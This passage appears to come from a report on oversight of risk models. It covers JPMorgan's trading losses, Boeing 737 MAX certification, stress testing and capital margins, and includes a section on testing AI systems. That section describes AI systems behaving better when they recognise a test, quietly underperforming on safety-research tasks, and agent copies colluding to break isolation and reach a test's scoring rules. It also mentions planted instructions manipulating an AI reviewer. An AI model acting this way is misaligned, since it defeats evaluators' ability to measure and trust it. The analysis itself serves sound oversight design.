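One internal reviewer challenged the traders but couldn't stop them. At the end of February, another of the bank's models estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion over a year in a severe market. The CIO's chief market risk officer told Martin-Artajo that the numbers looked "like garbage". C.S. Venkatakrishnan, who ran the bank's model-risk group, replied on 7 March that the model hadn't changed and that the portfolio's growth explained the increase. The actual loss was close to that estimate, though partly by luck, because the traders kept changing the portfolio. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that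 Venkatakrishnan had persuaded the head of the CIO too late to prevent the disastrous trades of late March. He was competent and had the right incentive, but he lacked the authority to halt trading while they argued.

International Business Times' *JP Morgan Earnings* quotes the bank's own investigator, Michael Cavanagh, blaming "sloppy implementation" and describing a stronger model review group. The subcommittee also recommended investigating any model that substantially lowers a bank's measured risk. A supervisor needs only the old and new risk figures to apply that rule.

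### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets selected employees of aircraft makers check some of their companies' designs on its behalf. It did this for the Boeing 737 MAX, whose larger engines tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing countered this with software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when the wing met the oncoming air at too steep an angle. The plane had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

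*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces MCAS through certification. In 2013, after a meeting about how to describe the system, a Boeing employee wrote that calling it a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". Boeing presented it to the FAA as a modification of an existing system that would activate only in limited conditions. The FAA therefore didn't examine it in detail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020).

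In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a mistaken MCAS activation within about four seconds, so it rated such a failure "major" rather than catastrophic. Under FAA guidance, a major failure can happen about once in 100,000 flight hours, while a catastrophic one should happen less than once in a billion. The assumption about pilots therefore allowed a failure rate 10,000 times higher. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that the lower rating also let Boeing avoid more complex safety assessments. However, the House committee describes a simulator session in which Boeing's own test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and considered the result catastrophic.

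In 2016, during flight tests, Boeing made MCAS more powerful so that it would also work at low speeds. It could now move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6 in the original design. Boeing didn't send the FAA documents describing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers didn't. According to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, the FAA engineer who reviewed the safety assessment didn't know about the extra power when he recommended letting Boeing oversee the system itself. The FAA official who approved removing MCAS from the pilots' manuals hadn't heard about the change either.

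Boeing had identified the failure of an angle sensor as potentially catastrophic, but accepted the risk because it considered such a failure extremely unlikely. The FAA never received that analysis. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that the safety assessment the agency did receive left out key assumptions about how pilots would react. The FAA certified the plane in March 2017.

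Boeing's disclosures about MCAS went to different FAA offices at different times, so no single reviewer could put together the new power, the single sensor and the assumption about pilots. This weakens the defence that Boeing didn't hide the system. Boeing told the House committee that its employees had mentioned MCAS to the FAA by name many times over the years and had called it new. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded that if the FAA's technical staff had known the details, they would probably have demanded a formal analysis, which would probably have found that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots use to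 raise the nose.

The FAA's review after the first crash found that an independent reviewer couldn't have assessed MCAS effectively from Boeing's safety documents. A regulator can check for this problem in advance by giving the safety documents to an engineer from another project and asking them to work out the safety rating. If the engineer can't, the regulator is relying on the manufacturer's word. Any change that gives a system more power should also reopen its safety assessment, even if the manufacturer considers the change small.

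Delegation also put Boeing's employees in a difficult position, because they checked designs for the FAA while Boeing paid them and wanted the plane certified on time. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general was still concerned about their independence. The inspector general also found that FAA engineers struggled to balance their own certification work with overseeing Boeing.

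Taking the work back doesn't guarantee independence, though. After the crashes, the FAA ran simulator tests to measure how fast pilots react to an MCAS failure. The Senate Commerce Committee, whose staff had interviewed whistleblowers, reported that Boeing "inappropriately influenced" those tests. A test can't fairly measure pilots' reaction times if someone has told them what to expect. The regulator should choose the crews and keep the manufacturer away from them until the tests are over.

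### The European Central Bank's review of internal models

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, had more success with its own reviewers. In 2016 it began its Targeted Review of Internal Models to check whether the models that banks used to set their capital requirements met the rules and gave comparable results. Teams from the ECB and national supervisors, with some hired consultants, carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. They made more than 5,000 findings, according to the ECB's final report in 2021.

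The effect on capital is better evidence than the number of findings, because reviewers can always find missing documents. The ECB's decisions raised the risk-weighted assets calculated with the reviewed models by about €275 billion, or 12%. At the traditional 8% minimum, that is €22 billion more capital. Random errors would have led to corrections in both directions that largely cancelled out, so the increase suggests that the banks had tended to resolve doubts in their own favour. Part of the increase may have come from the supervisors instead, since they look harder for errors that reduce capital and made some of their restrictions deliberately cautious. The increase also does not show that the new figures are right, because severe losses are too rare to test them.

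The ECB allowed banks to keep using internal models as long as they fixed the faults. It could enforce this because its decisions were binding and it could limit a model's use in the meantime. The OCC had similar power over JPMorgan, because banks needed its written approval to use an internal model for capital. The ECB looked for faults, while the OCC's examiners didn't react when they learned that VaR had halved. But the ECB's review took about five years, which is too slow for a system that its developer updates every few months.

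### Outside evaluators of frontier AI

Frontier AI developers often invite outside organisations to test their systems. These evaluators are like the reviewers a bank hires, but have fewer established rules to rely on. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes several attempts to supply such rules.

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 is a voluntary standard with a checklist that evaluators can use to show they had a basic level of independence, access and transparency during a test. It covers access to the AI system, data and documentation, but doesn't require access to the underlying code, the development process or the people who built the system. An evaluator could therefore meet the standard and measure how often a system breaks a rule without being able to ask the developers whether they had trained it on similar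 tests. The standard is useful for judging competence and incentive because readers can see the conditions under which the evaluator worked. It is of little use for judging influence because it doesn't oblige developers to act on the results.

Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose four assurance levels, from AAL-1 (limited assurance) to AAL-4 (very high). From AAL-2 upwards, auditors would have deep access to a company's systems, security and governance for months or longer, and could interview staff about how things work in practice. Interviews might have exposed the problem at Boeing, where different people knew different parts of it. Anthropic and OpenAI already hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. But auditors for that standard check whether management processes exist, a test that Boeing and the FAA would have passed.

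Bodkin and colleagues also want auditors to test whether people understand the work they are responsible for. Leading developers report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and the paper's analysis of open-source AI projects found that human reviewers commented less per line as the volume of code grew. In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor would pick an important piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. Such an audit would have caught JPMorgan's new model, whose designer couldn't explain why it gave lower results.

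The proposal gives auditors real influence, because a failed audit automatically halts the work. Its weak point is that the auditors would work inside the company. This would give them better access, but Boeing's delegated employees also had excellent access, and it wasn't enough. The company shouldn't be able to choose, pay or remove embedded auditors without the agreement of an outside body.

Outside evaluators also need to talk to a developer's staff. Even an employee assigned to talk to an evaluator could share something company policy protects, and employees who can't tell which conversations could get them fired will probably say less. The developer and evaluator could reduce this risk by agreeing in writing, before the work starts, on what staff may share and who will settle disputes.

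### AI as a reviewer

With so much to review, organisations have good reason to consider using AI for part of the work. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) explains how a bank could measure whether an AI agent helps. A bank that introduces an agent often digitises its records and automates routine tests at the same time. If it then compares the results with its old manual reviews, it will credit the agent with everything the automated tests found. The study therefore uses the automated tests without AI as the baseline, so an agent gets credit for detecting a fault only if those tests missed it.

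Ahmadi Achachlouei built six versions of an invented credit model containing five faults in total. The automated tests report three of them. One of the other two is a developer's claim that the model's predictions are accurate, when 45 borrowers in one group defaulted and the model had expected 20. The study then scored five simple scripts that imitate good and bad reviewers:

| Script's behaviour | All faults found | Faults found that the tests missed | Other errors |
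|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the ideal answers | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | None |
| Repeats the automated tests' report | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | None |
| Asks for more evidence every time | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 12 unnecessary requests |
| Treats harmless differences as faults | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 9 of 14 harmless differences reported |
| Believes the developer | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | All 3 false claims accepted |

None of the four bad reviewers found anything that the bank didn't already know. But when they are scored on all the faults they found, they look equally good, and each seems to find most of the problems. The same scoring would also overrate a human reviewer who copied the automated report.

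No AI agent has taken this test yet, so it provides no evidence of how well agents review models. A proper trial would also need many cases. An agent that made no errors in 12 independent cases could still have an error rate as high as 22%, using the 95% confidence calculation behind the rule of three, and lowering that bound to 1% would take 299 error-free cases. The test itself also needed review, because earlier versions passed all their own checks despite containing nine defects in total, including one where the software never ran the model it was supposed to compare.

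The study would let an agent propose findings but never approve a model or waive a test. This limit is sensible, partly because a developer's documents could contain hidden instructions that manipulate the agent. The cost may be hard to justify at a small bank. If an agent costs $100,000 to set up and $100 per review, and staff time costs $150 an hour, the agent must save about 67 hours on each of ten reviews to break even, or 14 hours on each of fifty.

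## Stress testing the system and its risk model

Reviewers can find no errors in a risk model and still not know how the system would cope with conditions worse than any on record. In a stress test, they specify such conditions and calculate, or try out, what would happen. The method is attractive when failures are rare because reviewers don't have to estimate how likely the conditions are. But a calculated stress test still needs a risk model, for example to turn a fall in house prices into a loss. That model has the least data on severe conditions, as NASA's engineers found when they used Crater on a large block of foam.

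### Designing a test

The designer must first choose a scenario. Copying the worst event on record is easy to defend, but it makes a milder test than it sounds. If a river's flood risk stays constant, the next 50 years have an even chance of bringing a worse flood than any in the last 50. Timing matters too, because a system may survive two shocks a year apart but not two in the same week.

Knock-on effects can be larger than the original shock. Suppose ten banks each hold $10 billion of the same bonds, and each assumes it could sell them in a crisis at a 5% discount. A regulator that tests the banks one at a time finds that each would lose $500 million. But if all ten sell at once and the discount reaches 20%, each loses $2 billion.

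Either the firm or its regulator can run the stress test. The firm knows its own system best but benefits from choosing mild assumptions. A regulator with its own model avoids this conflict of interest, but it still depends on the firms' data, and one mistake in its model affects every firm's result.

Publishing the results lets investors and researchers act on them. If the regulator also publishes the model and scenario before the test, outsiders can find errors in them, but firms can prepare for that exact test.

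The regulator should decide in advance what a bad result will trigger. If it triggers nothing, managers can dismiss the result, as a JPMorgan risk officer did when an internal model estimated that the traders could lose $6.3 billion. But an automatic, expensive consequence gives firms more reason to improve their result without reducing their risk.

### Reverse stress testing

An ordinary stress test covers only the scenarios its designers thought of. In a reverse stress test, reviewers start from a failure and look for events that would cause it. After the 2008 crisis, Britain's financial regulator began requiring banks to do this.

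Suppose a bank has $56 million of capital, $400 million of business loans, $300 million of mortgages and $200 million of government bonds. It becomes insolvent if it loses $56 million, which is 8% of its loans. If it recovers 60% of each defaulted loan, a fifth of its borrowers would have to default to cause that loss. Reviewers might consider that very unlikely and conclude that the bank is safe.

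But the bonds could also cause the failure. Suppose their price falls by 7% for every percentage point that interest rates rise. A rise of three points would take $42 million off their value, and losing only 2% of its loans would then make the bank insolvent. Accounting rules may let the bank ignore the fall in bond prices as long as it doesn't sell, but it would have to sell if enough depositors withdrew their money. Silicon Valley Bank failed in much this way in 2023. A reviewer who tested only recessions with falling interest rates would miss this risk.

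The search should also cover causes unrelated to loans, such as fraud or a payment agent that sends money to the wrong accounts. Reviewers can rank the causes they find by how few things would have to go wrong, and then look for a cheap way to block each one. They can never find every cause. The method also doesn't give the probability of any cause, so managers who don't want to spend money can call each one implausible.

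### Fukushima

Engineers had calculated a severe scenario for the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, but it didn't change the plant's design basis, the conditions a plant must be able to withstand. The plant's owner, TEPCO, originally designed it for a tsunami of about 3 metres and raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002. Reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above sea level.

Also in 2002, a government panel concluded that a major tsunami-causing earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where there was no record of one. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers put such an earthquake into their tsunami model and calculated that water could reach 15.7 metres at the site. Executives doubted the panel's assumption. They asked Japan's civil engineering society to study the question and kept the existing design basis in the meantime. TEPCO gave the 15.7-metre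 figure to its regulator on 7 March 2011.

Four days later, a tsunami flooded the site to a height of up to about 15 metres. It disabled most of the emergency generators and the equipment that distributed their power, much of it in basements, and three reactors melted down. The estimate was close partly by luck, since the actual earthquake was much larger than the one in the calculation.

TEPCO and its regulator didn't need that estimate to find the weakness. The Japanese parliament's investigation commission reported in 2012 that both had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity, which is the kind of result a reverse stress test produces.

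The executives had some reason to doubt the estimate. Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two of them in 2025, after lower courts had found the estimate too uncertain to oblige them to stop the plant. But watertight doors and a generator on higher ground would have cost far less than stopping the plant, and would have helped against any flood that rose above 10 metres. When a firm wants to study an alarming estimate further, an oversight body can agree on condition that the firm installs cheap protection first and finishes the study by a deadline.

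### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The US regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac made its stress test binding, but the test still failed. The two government-sponsored companies buy mortgages from lenders or guarantee them, and by June 2008 they held or guaranteed $5.2 trillion of US home loans. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) reconstructs what went wrong.

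Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) in 1992 to regulate Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and told it to base a capital requirement on a stress test. OFHEO took almost a decade to finish the test. From 2002, each company had to hold enough capital to survive ten years of bad housing and interest-rate conditions, plus another 30%. In a paper published by Fannie Mae, Joseph Stiglitz and two other economists concluded that a company meeting this standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force. In September 2008, the government declared them insolvent and took control, and the Treasury eventually provided $187.5 billion.

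The equations were out of date because OFHEO had estimated them from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated them. To isolate this problem, Frame and his co-authors gave the equations the actual path of house prices and interest rates, so unexpected changes in either couldn't explain any error. At the end of 2007, the equations predicted that about 0.5% of the companies' 30-year fixed-rate mortgages would default within two years, but about 2% did. One reason was that loans covering most of a home's value had become much riskier relative to smaller ones. In data from before 2000, people who borrowed more than 90% of a home's value were about four times as likely to default as those who borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008, they were 16 times as likely.

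The house-price scenario was also mild. OFHEO used the path of prices in Texas and three neighbouring states from 1984 to 1993, which included a fall of 11% from peak to trough. National prices fell by 18% after 2006. Frame and colleagues don't treat this gap as proof of a bad test, because the costs of a scenario so extreme that the companies could never fail might exceed its benefits. They are more critical of the timing, because prices in the scenario rose by 2% over the first ten quarters, although borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan.

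The next table shows when three versions of the test would have required more capital for these mortgages than the legal minimum of 0.45% of their value. All three use OFHEO's own house-price scenario.

| Version of the test | First requires more than the minimum | Requirement when the government took control |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original equations | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| Equations re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.7% |
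| Re-estimated, with extra variables such as local unemployment and credit scores | Near the end of 2007 | 3.7% |

The test would have shown a capital shortage by late 2006, almost two years before the takeover, if it had used the best equations and the actual fall in house prices. That comparison is generous because nobody in 2006 knew how far prices would fall, but the equations could have been re-estimated without that knowledge.

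Even the improved test had a serious gap, because it covered only existing loans. More than half of the companies' mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. According to the improved test, the companies could have survived the same housing crash two years earlier with no capital, which Frame and his co-authors find implausible. Congress's audit office had advised OFHEO in 2002 to leave out future loans because any assumption about them would be speculative, but leaving them out was also a very optimistic assumption.

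OFHEO may have failed to update the equations partly because it had to make them public. The law required it to publish the test in enough detail for anyone to reproduce it, so OFHEO printed every equation and estimate in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Any important change would have required a slow public procedure. But OFHEO was also politically weak, and keeping the model secret would not have protected it from pressure. It needed Congress to approve its budget each year, while the companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007.

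### How the Federal Reserve's test sets a capital buffer

The Federal Reserve stress tests banks with at least $100 billion in assets, and tests the largest every year. It calculates how far each bank's capital ratio would fall over nine quarters of a severe recession. The ratio is the bank's highest-quality capital, mostly shareholders' equity, divided by its risk-weighted assets. The bank's stress capital buffer is the largest fall in this ratio plus a year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5%.

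Suppose a bank's ratio starts at 12% and falls to a low of 9%, and a year of dividends equals 0.6% of its risk-weighted assets. Its buffer is 3.6%. With $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, it must hold $36 billion on top of its other requirements. If its capital drops into the buffer, it faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

*Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff memo, sets out a formula that makes the scenario harsher after a boom. Share prices fall by 50% plus half of the previous year's rise, with the extra fall capped at ten percentage points. They therefore fall by 58% after a 16% rise, but by 42% after a 16% drop. This helps to offset the optimism that builds up in good years.

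Unlike OFHEO, the Federal Reserve assumes that banks keep lending during the recession. Its *Stress Testing Policy Statement* explains that one bank might escape losses by cutting its lending, but if every bank did so, the recession would get worse. For banks with large trading or custody businesses, the Federal Reserve also includes the sudden default of the trading partner whose failure would cost the bank most.

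Under the policy statement's principle of conservatism, when several assumptions are reasonable and otherwise equal, the Federal Reserve chooses those that produce "larger losses or lower revenue". If it lacks good data on a portfolio, it uses a high loss rate from the range seen at other banks instead of the average. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, gives a good reason for this in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025). The test leaves out the damage several large banks would do to each other if they were in trouble at once, and cautious assumptions elsewhere help make up for that.

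In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices by 39%, according to regreport.info's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). The Federal Reserve (2026) estimated that the banks would lose more than $708 billion and that their combined capital ratio would fall by 1.6 percentage points. If a bank's ratio fell by that much, the test would raise its buffer above the 2.5% minimum only if its dividends exceeded 0.9% of its risk-weighted assets.

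That fall was the smallest since the buffer began in 2020, compared with 2.8 points in 2024. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) attributes the smaller fall to higher projected revenue, partly from high interest rates, rather than to lower losses. It criticizes the test for counting the income from high rates but not the full drop in the value of banks' bonds. Rates also fall as unemployment rises in the recession scenario, so it leaves out a recession in which inflation keeps rates high. The reverse stress test found a similar danger in the invented bank. The proposed 2026 test did include a separate market shock with sharply rising rates, but only for banks with large trading businesses.

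### The 2026 reform

On 30 September 2026, the Federal Reserve's board voted six to one to approve the biggest changes to the test in years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Each year the public will be able to comment on the scenarios and on any important change to the models. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn gives the fullest account of the other changes (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks, and only the one that causes the larger loss will count. From 2028, a bank's buffer will depend on the average of its two latest results.

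Using the worse of two shocks makes the test harder to game. A bank that arranges its trades to do well when interest rates rise could face a higher requirement if rates fall in the second shock. Banks could still game the test, though, because there are only two shocks and banks will see both in advance.

The Federal Reserve expects the reform to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements. Averaging two years of results could be enough to do this. The change from one two-year average to the next is half the difference between the newest result and the one from two years before. If results vary randomly around a steady level, that difference is typically as large as the difference between consecutive years, so averaging halves the swings.

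When risk is rising steadily, though, averaging delays the response. Suppose the projected fall in a bank's capital ratio goes from 2 percentage points to 4. The average is 3, so if the bank has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, it would hold $10 billion less capital than the latest test implies. The Levy Economics Institute points out that averaging currently makes banks hold more capital than the latest test implies, because projected falls have been shrinking.

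Supporters have a reasonable case for openness. Aiken and colleagues argue that it will let academics and banks find errors in the models, help banks plan, and give the public more reason to trust the results. A binding requirement is also hard to defend when nobody outside can check the equations behind it. Industry groups sued over this in December 2024. The staff memo admits that openness could lead banks to copy the official models and could delay changes while risks build up.

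Barr, who cast the vote against, thinks these drawbacks are too great. In the 2025 statement, he predicted that banks would object to anything that raised their requirements and ignore errors in their favour, so the comments would push capital down over time. Banks could move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate, or buy short-lived protection that works only in the test. They might also stop investing in their own risk models. If many banks bought the same favoured assets, the test would create a shared risk.

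Barr and the staff agree on most of the numbers but draw different conclusions. Barr calculated that the proposed credit, market and operational risk models would have projected about $115 billion more capital at banks after the 2024 or 2025 test than the old models did. The staff estimated that a revenue model that projects less income would offset most of this, lowering buffers by an average of 0.23 percentage points, which they called negligible. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model would rely partly on banks' own estimates and banks would have a reason to make those estimates more optimistic.

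Some evidence of delay already exists. *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (Federal Reserve, 2026) explains that the 2026 test mostly used the 2025 models while the Federal Reserve collected comments. The Federal Reserve also kept banks' existing buffers instead of updating them. Governor Barr called this the stagnation he had predicted (*Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, 2026). Michelle Bowman, the board's vice chair for supervision, replied in effect that waiting would let the Federal Reserve correct faults in its models first. One year without updates during a change of system is not conclusive, but a second would be hard to justify.

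OFHEO's history supports Barr's warning about slow changes, but under the 2025 proposal the Federal Reserve could still make the simple correction that OFHEO never made, re-estimating existing equations with new data, without seeking comments. It would have to seek comments on a new model or a conceptual change that would move any bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 points, or the average by 0.1. Adding a variable, as OFHEO should have done with credit scores, could therefore take much longer. OFHEO's history also weakens the case for openness, because its equations were public for years and nobody got them fixed.

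A compromise would be to publish each year's models and scenarios after the test. Outsiders could still look for errors, and banks wouldn't know exactly what the next test would contain. Barr has also proposed separating capital levels from the test results, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025). That would reduce the reward for gaming the test.

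It isn't clear whether the principle of conservatism survived the reform. It was still in the policy statement in mid-August 2026, six weeks before the vote, and 鲍 mentions no change to it. But the principle could remain in the policy while the models become less cautious. Barr's examples from the proposal include shorter assumed times for selling assets in a crisis, and operational losses that no longer rise in a recession. The staff had arguments for some of these changes, such as that a three-to-twelve-month selling period fits poorly with a shock meant to be instantaneous. The principle applies only when the choices are otherwise equal, so anyone can get around it by arguing that the milder assumption is more accurate. A better check is to run the old and new models on the same portfolios every year and publish the difference.

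### AI systems that react to tests

In January 2026, the British House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests to better prepare firms for a market shock caused by AI. Such a test might assume that 30 investment funds use the same language model, which advises them all to sell the same bonds on the same morning. This scenario has the same knock-on problem as the ten-bank example. An oversight body can also stress test an AI system directly by giving it conflicting instructions, false data, broken tools or a chance to exceed its permissions.

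Direct tests of an AI system can mislead because the system may behave differently when it is being tested. Bank tests mostly avoid this problem, since a loan doesn't change because someone is testing the bank. Even simple software can behave differently under test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and turn their pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which researchers discovered by measuring cars in ordinary driving. An AI system can develop such behaviour in training, without anyone programming it.

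Suppose a system breaks a rule in 1% of its ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 90% of tests. In 10,000 test tasks, it would break the rule about 10 times, so testers would estimate the rate at 0.1%. Running ten times as many tests would not correct the error. In general, if p is the true failure rate and r is the share of tests that the system recognises, the testers observe

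p × (1 − r)

They could correct for this if they knew r, but they usually don't. A clean record is also weaker evidence if the system recognised some of the tests. If it recognised 90% of 10,000 clean tests, only the other 1,000 count, and the upper bound from the rule of three rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000.

A system might also do worse work because of a task's stated purpose. For example, testers could give a system two matched sets of 1,000 coding tasks, describing one set as research on making AI more capable and the other as safety research. The system might complete 300 of the capability tasks but only 200 of the safety tasks, without disclosing that it is doing worse on the safety tasks.

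A system that reacts to how its work is described creates the same difficulty as one that recognises a test, though the two behaviours are different. Testers who saw only the safety version would underestimate the system's capabilities. In a test for a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computers, that error could make an unsafe system look safe.

A similar comparison can help show whether a system recognises tests. Testers can compare its results on two versions of the same task, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary work. A large gap shows that the system is reacting to the difference, but a small gap is weaker evidence that it isn't, because it may have recognised both versions as tests.

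AI systems could also attack the test itself. Suppose testers give 1,000 copies of an AI agent the same cybersecurity task and try to isolate them from each other. If some copies find a way to exchange messages, they might work together to break into an outside computer that holds the scoring rules.

A break-out like this could harm people who have nothing to do with the test, so testers need to plan for one as they would for a leak from a laboratory. The messages would also undermine the statistics, because testers may be able to treat the agents' attempts as roughly independent only while the agents stay isolated. Once agents share information, one agent's discovery can change hundreds of results, and the test may provide only as much evidence as a few independent trials. Testers should therefore check the records of what agents did and whom they contacted before counting any scores.

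Publishing a test is riskier with AI than with banks. Bank staff have to study a published model and rearrange a portfolio to exploit it, whereas a published AI test may end up in the next system's training data. A developer could publish its methods and retired tests, while an outside evaluator keeps the current tests private. The evaluator can compare the failure rate in tests with the rate in a random sample of ordinary tasks. If ordinary use has a higher failure rate than the tests predicted, the tests are too easy or the system is recognising them.

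An oversight body should weigh good and bad test results differently. If a system breaks a serious rule in a realistic test, that shows it can do so, whether or not it detected the test. Good behavior is reassuring only to the extent that there is evidence the system would behave the same way outside testing.

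## Adjusting a risk estimate for what the model may miss

When testing suggests that a risk estimate is too low but doesn't show by how much, an oversight body can keep the estimate and add a margin for what the model misses. It then has to decide where to add the margin, how large to make it, and when to remove it.

### Where a correction can enter

Suppose a bank expects 2% of its $400 million of business loans to default this year and expects to lose 40% of the money on each loan that defaults, so its expected loss is $3.2 million. The data behind these estimates come from good years, so reviewers want to raise the figure to $4 million. They could do this in four places.

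| Place | Correction | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Assume higher unemployment, so that the model predicts defaults of 2.5% | $4m |
| Parameter | Raise the loss on each default from 40% to 50% | $4m |
| Output | Add 25% to the model's result | $4m |
| Separate charge | Leave the model alone and set aside $0.8m for a new type of loan with no default history | $3.2m + $0.8m |

The total is the same each time, but the corrections have different weaknesses. Assuming higher unemployment works only if the model links unemployment to defaults correctly. Raising the loss on every default treats a loan secured by a warehouse like an unsecured one. Adding 25% to the result is easy to see and remove, but it doesn't help a loan officer tell which loans are riskier. A separate charge is often the only option when the model can't represent the risk.

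Corrections made separately to the same estimate compound. If a bank's economists, modellers and risk committee each add 25% without telling the others, an expected loss of $3.2 million becomes $6.25 million, nearly double, although nobody chose an increase that large. A bank can avoid this by listing every correction to a model in one place.

### The European margin of conservatism

The European Banking Authority, which writes detailed rules for EU banks and their supervisors, separates correcting an estimate from being cautious about it. Under its *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017), a bank first corrects known errors to reach a best estimate, which may be higher or lower than the original. It then adds a margin of conservatism, which can never lower the result. The margin has three parts: category A for faults in data and methods,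 B for changes in lending or in the outside world, and C for ordinary statistical error.

Here is how a bank might apply this to the default rate of a group of loans:

| Step | Default rate |
|---|---|
| Average in the bank's records | 2.0% |
| Remove old cases that don't meet the current definition of default | −0.2 |
| **Best estimate** | **1.8%** |
| Category A: staff had to guess which old cases to remove | +0.1 |
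| Category B: the bank relaxed its lending standards last year | +0.2 |
| Category C: the records cover a limited number of loans | +0.1 |
| **Estimate used for capital** | **2.2%** |

A supervisor can see from this that 0.4 percentage points of the 2.2% were added for caution. The bank must report each category separately and have a plan to repair the faults behind A and B. Once it has repaired those faults, it can remove the margins for them. The margin for category C must always be above zero because no bank has unlimited data.

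The size of the category C margin depends heavily on the amount of data. With 20,000 independent loan-years, the typical sampling error in a default rate of 1.8% is about 0.09 percentage points. With 200 loan-years and no defaults, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5%, so nearly the whole estimate is margin. *The Estimation Risk and the IRB Supervisory Formula*, an EBA staff paper, proposes a way to set the correction. If a bank wants defaults to exceed its estimate in only 1 year in 1,000 but ignores the error in its own default rate, they will exceed it more often than that. The paper raises the estimate until the chance is 1 in 1,000 again. This is a sensible standard for sampling error, but it relies on the formula that turns the default rate into a distribution of losses.

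Banks currently calculate category C in many different ways. The EBA's discussion paper *Simplification and assessment of the credit risk framework* (2026) considers standardising the calculation, which would make banks easier to compare, and offering a simpler optional method for A and B. It also warns that the methods can give "overly conservative results" for loans that rarely default. That claim is harder to judge, because a group of loans with almost no defaults provides little evidence that the margin is too big.

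The scheme discourages banks from looking hard for faults, because finding more of them means adding a larger margin. The EBA partly deals with this by making banks count faults found by validators, internal auditors and outside reviewers, so whether the margin is adequate depends on the quality of their reviews.

### Overlays on loan losses

An overlay covers something specific that a model leaves out. Suppose a bank has lent $50 million to farmers, and its loss model uses their payment records but not the weather. When a drought begins, the model still predicts defaults of 2%, while the bank's farm lenders expect 6%. If the bank loses 40% of each defaulted loan, the extra four percentage points of defaults raise expected losses by $0.8 million, and the bank adds that amount to its provision for loan losses.

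The bank should reduce the overlay as the model's estimate begins to include the losses the overlay covers. After some farmers miss payments, the model might raise its estimate by $0.5 million. The bank should then cut the overlay to $0.3 million, or it will count the same losses twice. This is easy to forget because one team often runs the model and another sets the overlay.

Provisions also appear in a bank's published accounts, which limits how cautious they can be. A footnote to the 2011 guidance says that adjustments for model uncertainty in those accounts must follow accounting rules, and international rules require an unbiased estimate of credit losses. The drought overlay meets that standard because it corrects a known omission. Adding an extra 10% "to be safe" would bias the estimate, and managers could use it to hide profits in good years and release them in bad ones. A bank that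 wants a general cushion should hold it as capital.

The 2026 guidance from the Federal Reserve and the other agencies lists overlays, adjustment and redevelopment as possible responses when a model stops performing as expected. An overlay is the quickest and cheapest of these, so it may stay in place for years. Under the 2011 guidance, if staff override a model often, or their overrides consistently improve its results, the model probably needs revision.

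### Risk factors with too few real prices

International bank rules use separate charges for some market risks. A risk factor is a market price or rate that affects the value of a bank's trades, such as the yield on a company's bonds. A bank can include it in an internal model only if there are enough real prices for it. Clarus' *FRTB Risk Factor Eligibility Test (RFET)* sets out the two ways to pass, counting no more than one price per day:

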